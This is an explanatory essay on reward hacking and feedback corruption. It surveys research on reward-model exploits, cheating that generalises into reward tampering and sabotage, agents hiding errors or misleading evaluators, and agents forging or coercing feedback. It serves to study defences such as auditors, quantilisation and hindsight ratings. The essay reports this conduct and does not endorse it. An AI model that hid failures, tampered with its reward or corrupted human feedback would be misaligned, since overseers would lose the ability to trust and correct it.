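Everitt and Hutter describe an even broader rule. A powerful reward model could learn in advance that a situation is bad whenever the agent has shut off its cameras, even if no dirt appears in the picture. This rule would cover cutting a cable, causing a short circuit, and methods nobody had tried yet.

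There is some evidence that reward models already contain the information such rules need. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models for language models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each pairing a sound answer with one that exploits a weakness in scoring. The pairs covered 13 kinds of exploit, and the models failed severely on some of them. The paper then corrected the models without retraining them. A reward model of this type turns an answer into a long list of numbers, x, and computes its score as the dot product w · x, where w is a fixed list of weights. From a small set of example pairs, the method finds directions d₁, d₂ and so on that are associated with exploits, and removes them from the weights:

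w′ = w − (w · d₁)d₁ − (w · d₂)d₂ − …

The formula assumes that the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Moving an answer along any of these directions no longer changes its score. The edited models resisted exploits better than models given further training, and they kept their general ability. The analysis in *HARVE* also suggests that exploitation has several dimensions and can't be reduced to isolated surface cues, so correcting a single direction would probably miss much of it.

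### Do corrections carry over to new exploits?

In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that fool a reward model, train the reward model on them, and then attack it again to see whether it can still be fooled. In the experiments below, the reward model reads exactly what the language model wrote, so the exploits rely on scoring errors rather than corrupted observations. The experiments still show how well training on known exploits protects the reward model against new ones.

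In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained copies of a small reward model against different attacks, then tried every attack on every copy. Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one, using typing errors, swaps guided by the reward model's parameters, or swaps for words that another language model rates as plausible. Each of these three could make up to 512 rounds of edits, testing 256 candidates per round. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the average number of rounds for the first three attacks, counting a failure as 512, and the success rate for the fourth.

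| Trained against | Typing errors | Guided swaps | Plausible-word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Combination | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training against typing errors also made guided swaps much harder, and vice versa. Neither did much against inserted sentences, and successful insertions became rare only when the training included them. Tamber and colleagues conclude that, across the reward models and search-engine models they tested, robustness often transfers poorly between attacks that edit text and attacks that insert it.

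The number of rounds directly measures how long a search takes. The combined training nearly tripled the search for a useful set of typing errors, from 98 rounds to 276. But swapping in plausible words still worked 97% of the time, and the search for those swaps grew only from 49 rounds to 83. Because an agent can choose the easier attack, the combined training lengthened its search by about 70%.

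Even this correction helped in ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues trained language models against the corrected and uncorrected reward models and used another language model as a judge to compare their answers. In one pair of runs, the judge preferred the model trained on the corrected rewards in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The models trained on corrected rewards also drifted less from their starting point.

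Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a more flexible attacker, a language model trained to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. The targets included three leading reward models, and human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of the cases they examined. One of the three gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one of these models hardly worked on the others.

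The correction consisted of adding about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data of a smaller reward model and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the corrected rewards kept outperforming their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took about three times as much computing power as ordinary training.

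The reward model seems to have a limited number of weaknesses that are running out, but these may be only the weaknesses that this attacker could find. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacker misses any answer that fools both reward models. They also found that adding many more than 1,000 examples made the trained language models worse, which they suspect happened because the examples were too alike. A reward model trained from scratch may also have new weaknesses, as in the counselling experiment described earlier.

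### Detecting exploitation in general

Another approach is to train a separate detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two systems against each other. A language model called the Hacker earned reward for answers that scored highly and escaped detection. A small network called the Auditor learned to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activity. When the researchers later trained an ordinary language model, they multiplied each reward by a factor based on the Auditor's estimate that the answer was genuine:

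reward = reward model's score × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated 20% likely keeps 4%.

The experiments covered three bad habits: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and cheating to pass programming tests. Each Auditor was trained on only one habit, and its effect was measured on all three.

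| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy shortened answers almost as well as one trained on length. Neither reduced cheating on code nearly as much, which required training on examples of that cheating. So sycophancy and length behave roughly like one kind of exploit, while cheating on code is largely separate.

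Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers. With one language model, this reduced cheating on code from 56.9% to 32.3%, while the Auditor reduced it to 18.4%. They argue that retraining repairs the reward model only once, so the policy can eventually find a way past the repair. But they also froze the Auditor during this stage, so it could not learn about new exploits either. The Auditor's advantage may instead come from the information it uses. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, whereas the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

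### Cheating also carries over

An agent can generalise from its exploits as well. In the same study, a Hacker trained only to cheat on code was sycophantic in 58.7% of tests, up from 36.2%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in its test environment also cheated on unfamiliar programming problems, though less often on harder ones, where cheating is more difficult. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models shifting from relying on one loophole to pursuing whatever the evaluator makes easiest to optimise. Closing one loophole does little to reduce such a model's tendency to look for another.

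In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, beginning with political flattery. The models occasionally went on to rewrite the code that computed their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. Training them to stop the earlier, milder cheating made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

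MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar limit to correction in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Further training from human feedback on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Beigi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a model can learn to appear compliant while monitored and pursue other aims when unobserved. Penalising exploits that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide them.

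### When the agent improves and the reward model does not

The number of ways an agent can fool the reward model depends on how far ahead it can plan. An agent with ten options at each step can choose among 1,000 three-step plans or a million six-step plans. If one plan in 1,000 fools the reward model, an agent that plans three steps ahead has one trick, and an agent that plans six steps ahead has 1,000. If people corrected the reward model for every trick available to the weaker agent, the stronger one would still have nearly all of its tricks.

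Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that improves itself but not its reward model. The danger is that such an agent keeps finding new ways to fool the reward model, even after corrections. An agent that protects its current objective would also resist an upgrade to the reward model.

Developers who control the training can upgrade both the agent and the reward model. Tamber and colleagues, for instance, built each reward model from the same language model that they later trained against it. A frozen detector is more vulnerable to new exploits. Beigi and colleagues expect theirs to keep working because the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would, but a much more capable policy might find exploits that the Hacker did not.

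### Asking about behaviour before it happens

People can also run the agent's search themselves and correct what it finds before the agent acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST that does this in three stages:

1. Learn a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, such as random actions.
2. Use it to invent hypothetical behaviour, ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train the reward model on the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied.
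3. Give the reward model to an agent that plans.

The method invents four kinds of behaviour: some that the reward model scores very highly, some that it scores very low, some on which several reward models disagree, and some unlike anything labelled before. The high-scoring kind matters most here, because it is what a reward-seeking agent would choose. If the reward model has a flaw, this behaviour is likely to exploit it, and the person can correct the flaw before any agent has profited from it. To keep the examples understandable, the method chooses the behaviour τ that maximises

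J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how well the behaviour fits the chosen kind, p is the behaviour's probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets the weight given to realism.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations showed it moving up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in the same direction. The first high-scoring examples were therefore in the far corner, beyond the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later examples moved to the goal. The final reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour that had occurred in training, where the agent started far from the trap. They learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time when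 they started near it.

Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour their method. In the map experiment, they did not require its examples to be realistic (λ = 0), so it could ask about any position, including the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and in use, the method did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game, unconstrained examples were incomprehensible, and the method worked best when the examples had to be realistic. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels.

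In the thermostat example, the method would need a model of the environment that includes the lamp's effect on the sensor. It could not learn that effect from random behaviour that never switched on the lamp. The person would also have to see the imagined room itself, not just a sensor reading of 70.

### Optimising less hard

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, leaves the corruptions in place but makes the agent less likely to choose them. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options that score above some threshold, instead of taking the option with the highest score. If most of the options above the threshold are honest, the agent will probably pick an honest one, even if a corrupted option scores highest.

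Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, calculated how well this works in a simplified world with N states and rewards from 0 to 1. In at most q of the states, the reward that the agent sees differs from the true reward. The agent explores every state, picks at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The argument goes as follows:

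1. High rewards are common by assumption, so at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold.
2. At most q of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q / ((1 − δ)N).
3. A corrupt state may be worth nothing, but every other state that passes is worth at least δ.
4. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an expected true reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states meet it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its expected true reward is at least about 0.94, whereas an agent that maximises the observed reward could get none.

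A small experiment used a board with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four honest goal tiles worth 0.9 each. With four goals, Q-learning earned an average true reward of about 0.01 per step, and a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one goal, the same agent earned just 0.05. Results varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed on it.

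The guarantee assumes that the agent can reach every state, never gets trapped, and can stay in any state it likes, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely possible outside toy problems. They define another version that doesn't require the agent to stay in one state, but its guarantee can be much weaker, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

Many states must also have high true rewards. For example, at least half might need a true reward of 0.5 or more. This condition fails on the diamond board, where four fake diamonds earn 4 per step and honest work earns 1, so any threshold above a quarter of the maximum leaves only corrupted plans. Quantilisation works better when cheating scores only slightly more than honest work. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent that circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly scored only about 20% more than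 a winning boat. A quantilising agent could give up that 20% and choose among many ways of winning.

Quantilisation also works well only if corrupt states are rare. If they make up 10% of all states, the guaranteed reward falls from 0.94 to 0.47, and at 25% it falls to 0.25. Quantilisation can therefore handle a few corrupt states, but it offers little protection once a more capable agent has found many. If nothing limits which rewards may be corrupt, Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent learning from rewards alone can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent. Human feedback can help because it provides evidence besides the reward. Their results also assume that the same states stay corrupt, and they leave open the case in which the agent creates the corruption itself, for example by building a delusion box.

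## What if the human is fooled by the same observations?

In 2017, OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. Evaluators judged the robot from video clips, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* cites this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

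In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the clips were misleading rather than corrupted, because the camera accurately showed a hand in front of an object. The effect on the feedback is the same. Everitt and Hutter's defence needs a person who can learn about the world in a way that the trick does not affect. The occupants of the cold room can do this because they feel the temperature, but the robot's evaluators had only the camera's picture. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents the same method as a way for people to spot and correct undesired behaviour, but they can correct only what the clips reveal.

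### How feedback can reinforce a corruption

Suppose the thermostat's building is empty, and a supervisor in another city compares clips of the thermometer's readings. With the lamp on, the thermometer reads 70 throughout. With the heater on, it starts at 50 and takes three steps to get close to 70, so the supervisor honestly prefers the clip with the lamp.

In the worked comparison earlier, the reward model gave the lamp clip a total of 1.0 and the heater clip 0.5, and one label from the occupants reversed that order. The supervisor's label instead favors the lamp clip. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.62, so with the same step size of 0.5, each total moves by 0.5 × 0.38, or about 0.19. The lamp clip rises to 1.19, the heater clip falls to 0.31, and the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.88.

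Faster retraining now makes things worse, because it strengthens the reward for the lamp sooner. The adaptation lag never ends, so any trick that earns more per step than honest work is worth searching for, however long the search takes. An agent with a dynamic reward function is also no longer deterred, since it expects approval where it used to expect complaints. The supervisor's mistake is a side effect of the lamp, so none of this requires the agent to interfere with the feedback on purpose, which is a separate problem.

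### Looking good and being good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training selects for when the human has only partial observations. The human sees observations O(s) of the full history of the world, s, and has a belief B about which histories could have produced them. Each history has a true value G(s), and the human compares two clips by their expected values under B.

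Designers who fit the reward model as if the human had seen everything end up with a different function:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all histories s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

G_obs is the average value of the histories that the human thinks could have produced the observations. J is the average true value of a policy's behaviour, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. Training on the human's comparisons maximises J_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the human.

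The human can err in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues average both over a policy's behaviour and use them to define two faults, each relative to some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
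- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower J.

A policy with the first fault looks better partly because the human overrates it more. A policy with the second gives the human a fairer picture of its work, but the work suffers too much as a result. Lang and colleagues compare such a policy to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

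Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Take one policy that looks best but is not the best, and another that is the best but does not look it. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The reason follows from the definitions, which imply that every policy satisfies

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs makes it deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J makes it overjustification.

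### An installation that fails silently

In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The human sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r measures how much the human minds the hiding. Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that when the log does not mention CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it or that it tried and hid the failure.

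| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | How it looks to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the human averages this with the 1 for an agent that stopped, and arrives at −2. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look better than logging it would, although the result is worse. Success is worth 11 either way, so hiding errors looks like the best plan, and training selects it.

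The human can prevent this by assigning a hidden failure a probability above 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. Above that threshold, hiding errors no longer looks best. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with this example, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

But a suspicious human can also lead training to select a worse plan. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and that the human is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best plan is now to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the human estimates its value at −4.4 because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the human estimates this correctly, so training selects that plan even though it will probably fail. This is overjustification, since the agent attempts the installation only because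 an open failure looks better to the human than a silent log.

### Can the learner allow for what the human believes?

In both cases, the reward model went wrong because it treated the human's judgement of a log as a judgement of what had happened. A learner that knew the human's beliefs could interpret the feedback correctly. Lang and colleagues show that such a learner can sometimes recover the true value of every history, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other cases, several value functions fit the feedback equally well, and they call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity".

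This problem arises in the installation example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the human thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of their values, which is 11. Both values could be 11, but the feedback also fits a value of 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off. A learner that settled on the second pair would hide errors even though it had modelled the human perfectly.

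Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four small cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with.

No one could write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these beliefs with a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and a number for how strongly the person believes each is present. In the robot's case, a learner with a model of the evaluators' belief that the hand was holding the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to a hand in front of a ball.

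The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to separate all the feature combinations that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a broader belief model instead of the exact one, provided the broader model can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but the proposal is preliminary and they did not test it.

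This approach assumes that the learner has information the human lacks. In Lang and colleagues' analysis, the agent sees the full state of the world and the learned values apply to states. If the reward model receives only the video the evaluators watch, it can learn that they value grasping but cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one. To distinguish them, it would need information from another sensor or from the agent's own knowledge of the world.

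### Do language models learn to mislead their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. One language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one specific to the task and one fitted to general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. The programming model earned reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. These tests imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

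Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 who judged answers to the questions could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The ten who judged the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
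|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the answers themselves. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Wrong programs written before training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some written after training passed every test. The later programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

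In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and dispute what these results mean. The reward models that scored answers to the questions never saw the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. During training, the language model saw only the start of each passage, which in roughly 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the model could not find the right answer, it could raise its reward only by making its answer more convincing.

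They reran one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how convincing the better-informed model's remaining mistakes would be.

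*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the missing passage as realistic because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about training in which the evaluator can check the answer, but better evidence about the case at issue here, in which the evaluator sees only the agent's account of the facts. The rerun supports this reading, since restoring the passage raised accuracy from the level of guessing to 72%.

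A more recent paper, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), studies agents that take many actions and raters who rarely inspect the whole record. Ordinary training for success drove the rate of deception to nearly 100% on all three of its tasks, because the agents could succeed more often by taking actions that the raters did not see. On a search task, some agents also concealed their use of forbidden tools. However, deception is not inevitable when raters have a partial view. The paper's own training method, e-PoG, brought deception close to 0%, and on the search task and a shopping task it also achieved the highest success rate without forbidden tools.

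### Hiding information for the human's benefit

A reward-seeking agent hides errors because hiding them raises its reward. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent that wanted exactly what the human wants would ever hide anything. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the human more information.

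In the simplest case, the assistant reveals errors. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human can then run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human skips it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant shares this reward, so it switches logging on. Training on human approval can favour leaving logging off, because it rewards the agent for how the log looks rather than for what the human achieves by reading it.

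But Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to hide information:

- It knows something that it has no other way to convey. A human asks for a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. If three out of ten work, a human who picks from the full list succeeds 30% of the time. By removing the other seven from the list, the assistant ensures success.
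- It wants to learn what the human prefers. A human who has to choose between two similar computers reveals little by choosing. If the assistant makes one of them look like a different type, the choice reveals which type the human prefers, and the assistant can use this in later decisions.
- The human makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues imagine a human who must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better.

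The third case depends on a standard model of human error, in which people choose wrongly more often when less is at stake. With the manual, the human picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average and the human picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. The summary's advantage is small, and it would disappear if the human used the manual's extra detail without error.

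The first reason disappears if the assistant can tell the human what it knows, and the second if the human can also tell the assistant what they want. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes time and that the two may misunderstand each other. In a simulated choice among five products, an assistant with no private information could only do harm by hiding products. The more private information the assistant had, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where the human lost too much information.

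An overseer who discovers that an agent has hidden something therefore cannot conclude that it has the wrong goal. In principle, a human who knows the rule by which the assistant hides things can still form accurate beliefs. For example, if they know that it removes incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. Lang and colleagues make a similar point about approval, noting that J_obs would equal J if the human knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. Nobody knows a trained neural network's policy that well, so the human needs evidence that does not come through the agent.

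### What an independent view requires

A second sensor is independent only if the trick that fools the first does not also fool the second. A camera to the side of the robot would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball, while another camera next to the first would have shown almost the same picture. The person giving feedback also has to see the second sensor's output, or the reward model will keep learning from mistaken approval.

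Independent sensors lengthen the agent's search but do not end it, because the agent can look for tricks that fool both. In the earlier example, 100 of the thermostat's 1,000 tricks fooled the reward model, and a random search took ten steps to find one. If a second thermometer across the room exposed 90% of these, ten would remain and the search would take 100 steps, well above the 20 at which searching stopped being worthwhile. A thermostat that could simulate its tricks while the heater ran would still find the ten.

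People can also wait to see how things turn out before they judge. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps, using a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, while the customer knows only what they need, such as a television with 8K resolution. A customer who rates the conversation as soon as it ends is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. Liang and colleagues instead collected the rating after simulating the purchase and its result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot distort the simulated result in its favor by lying.

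The researchers trained two versions of a small language model, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight, with a larger language model playing the customers. Then 200 people used the two chatbots. The true utility was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

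| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People who judged the two chatbots on the spot could hardly tell them apart and slightly preferred the worse one. In one example, the worse chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

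The outcome in this study came from a table of product features that the chatbot could not change. In real use, the human may learn the outcome from another observation that the agent can corrupt, such as a sales report that the agent writes itself. People also never discover some mistakes. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have known to complain.

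Waiting also lengthens the adaptation lag, which gives the agent more time to earn reward from the trick. Even so, a late but accurate judgement is better than quick approval of the lamp.

On-site inspection can be prompt and accurate, but it is expensive, so people will usually inspect only some of what the agent does. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few judgements based on full information with many cheaper ones based on partial information. Whether this helps depends on the proportions. Suppose that 20% of the labels come from visitors to the room, who always prefer the heater, and 80% from people who read the thermometer log and always prefer the lamp. A reward model that gives all the labels equal weight will still score the lamp clip higher, because the visitors are in the minority.

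The visitors' reports have to override the other labels. Over ten steps, the thermostat earned 10 points with the lamp and 7 with the heater. If a visitor who finds the lamp can cancel the reward for the whole episode, the lamp earns an average of 10(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes with a visit, so the heater earns more once p exceeds 30%. If the thermostat loses 100 points instead of 10 when caught, visits to just over 3% of episodes are enough. The visits must also be unpredictable. A thermostat that learned that visitors come only on Mondays could use the heater on Mondays and the lamp for the rest of the week.

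## What stops the agent from corrupting the feedback instead?

Everitt and Hutter imagine a city, AItopia, where an AI called AIgov manages the water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents submit their preferences through a web page, and AIgov's reward model learns from them. While experimenting with a better version of the page, AIgov discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves all its own actions, including submitting these approvals, and the residents' preferences count for less and less.

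This is data corruption, which covers interference with the feedback data, the people who give it, or what those people see. A secure web page would not prevent all of it. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward. In a third, an agent hacks its supervisor's news feed and inserts stories about how much good the agent has done.

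Once the agent controls the feedback, the human no longer has any input, and retraining the reward model only increases the reward for producing more false data.

### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt the data if it expects the false data to mislead the reward model into giving it more reward. A thermostat that forges messages from satisfied occupants has a direct incentive. An agent has an indirect incentive if it has any other reason to prefer a plan that corrupts the data. Suppose the lamp draws so much power that it shuts down the router carrying the occupants' complaints. A thermostat that chooses the lamp only for its effect on the sensor has an indirect incentive, because it would choose the same plan if the router stayed on.

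Everitt and Hutter make the distinction exact by comparing two plans that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, but to different feedback data. If the agent values the plans differently, it has a direct incentive to influence that data.

One example uses a dynamic reward function, which evaluates plans using the feedback still to come, and a reward model that works like a lookup table. The true reward is always below 0.5, but the agent can add an entry to the table that gives a score of 1 to whatever it has just done. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, adding such an entry at every step is worth 10 in total, while working without tampering is worth less than 5.

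An indirect incentive is mainly dangerous when the corruption reinforces itself. Everitt and Hutter describe an action that adds a data entry giving the maximum reward for repeating it. An agent that takes this action once by accident may repeat it forever. Without such a loop, the agent will eventually do something that leaves the data intact, and people can then correct the reward model.

### The conflict over learning speed

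A reward model that learns slowly is harder to mislead. In the earlier worked comparison, cutting the step size by a factor of ten raised the number of labels needed from one to nine, and this applies to false labels too.

Everitt and Hutter expect that a reward model will often punish data corruption at first, but that most practical ones would give in to a long enough stream of false data. To illustrate, suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, and that forging feedback earns nothing for F steps and 1 per step after that. Over T steps, forging pays if

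T − F > 0.6T, which rearranges to F < 0.4T.

An agent that plans 100 steps ahead will forge feedback if the forgeries change the reward model within 40 steps. Slowing the model's response from 10 steps to 50 would therefore prevent forgery. But if genuine complaints also take 50 steps to have an effect, the adaptation lag for the lamp rises from 10 steps to 50. By the earlier break-even calculation, it would then be worthwhile for the agent to search for a new trick for up to 33 steps, rather than about 7.

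The agent may also produce feedback much faster than people do. If AIgov submits 1,000 preferences for each one the residents submit, raising the number of labels the reward model needs from 10 to 50 delays the residents' corrections by 40 steps but AIgov's forgeries by only a small fraction of a step.

A shorter planning horizon helps too. An agent that plans only 20 steps ahead will not forge feedback unless doing so changes the model within 8 steps, but it also can't carry out longer projects. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for ways to remove the direct incentive to forge feedback.

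### Four ways to remove the direct incentive

Everitt and Hutter prove that, in each of the four designs below, the agent is indifferent between plans that differ only in the feedback data they produce. All four designs assume current-reward optimisation, because an agent that could gain by overwriting its reward signal would not need to corrupt the data.

**Stationary rewards.** A stationary reward function does not depend on future feedback, so falsifying that feedback cannot make a plan look better. The proof covers only agents that ignore future changes to their own objective. Other agents have a reason to resist correction, and Everitt and Hutter warn that they could incapacitate the people who provide the feedback. The indirect incentive also remains, so an accident like the self-reinforcing action can still trap the agent.

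**An integrated Bayesian learner.** In this design, the agent has no separate reward model to fool. It holds beliefs about what people want, updates them by the rules of probability, and uses these same beliefs to judge its plans. Such an agent can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction of its choice, because its present belief in a reward function R already equals the average of its possible future beliefs:

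P(R) = the sum over all feedback d of P(d) · P(R | d).

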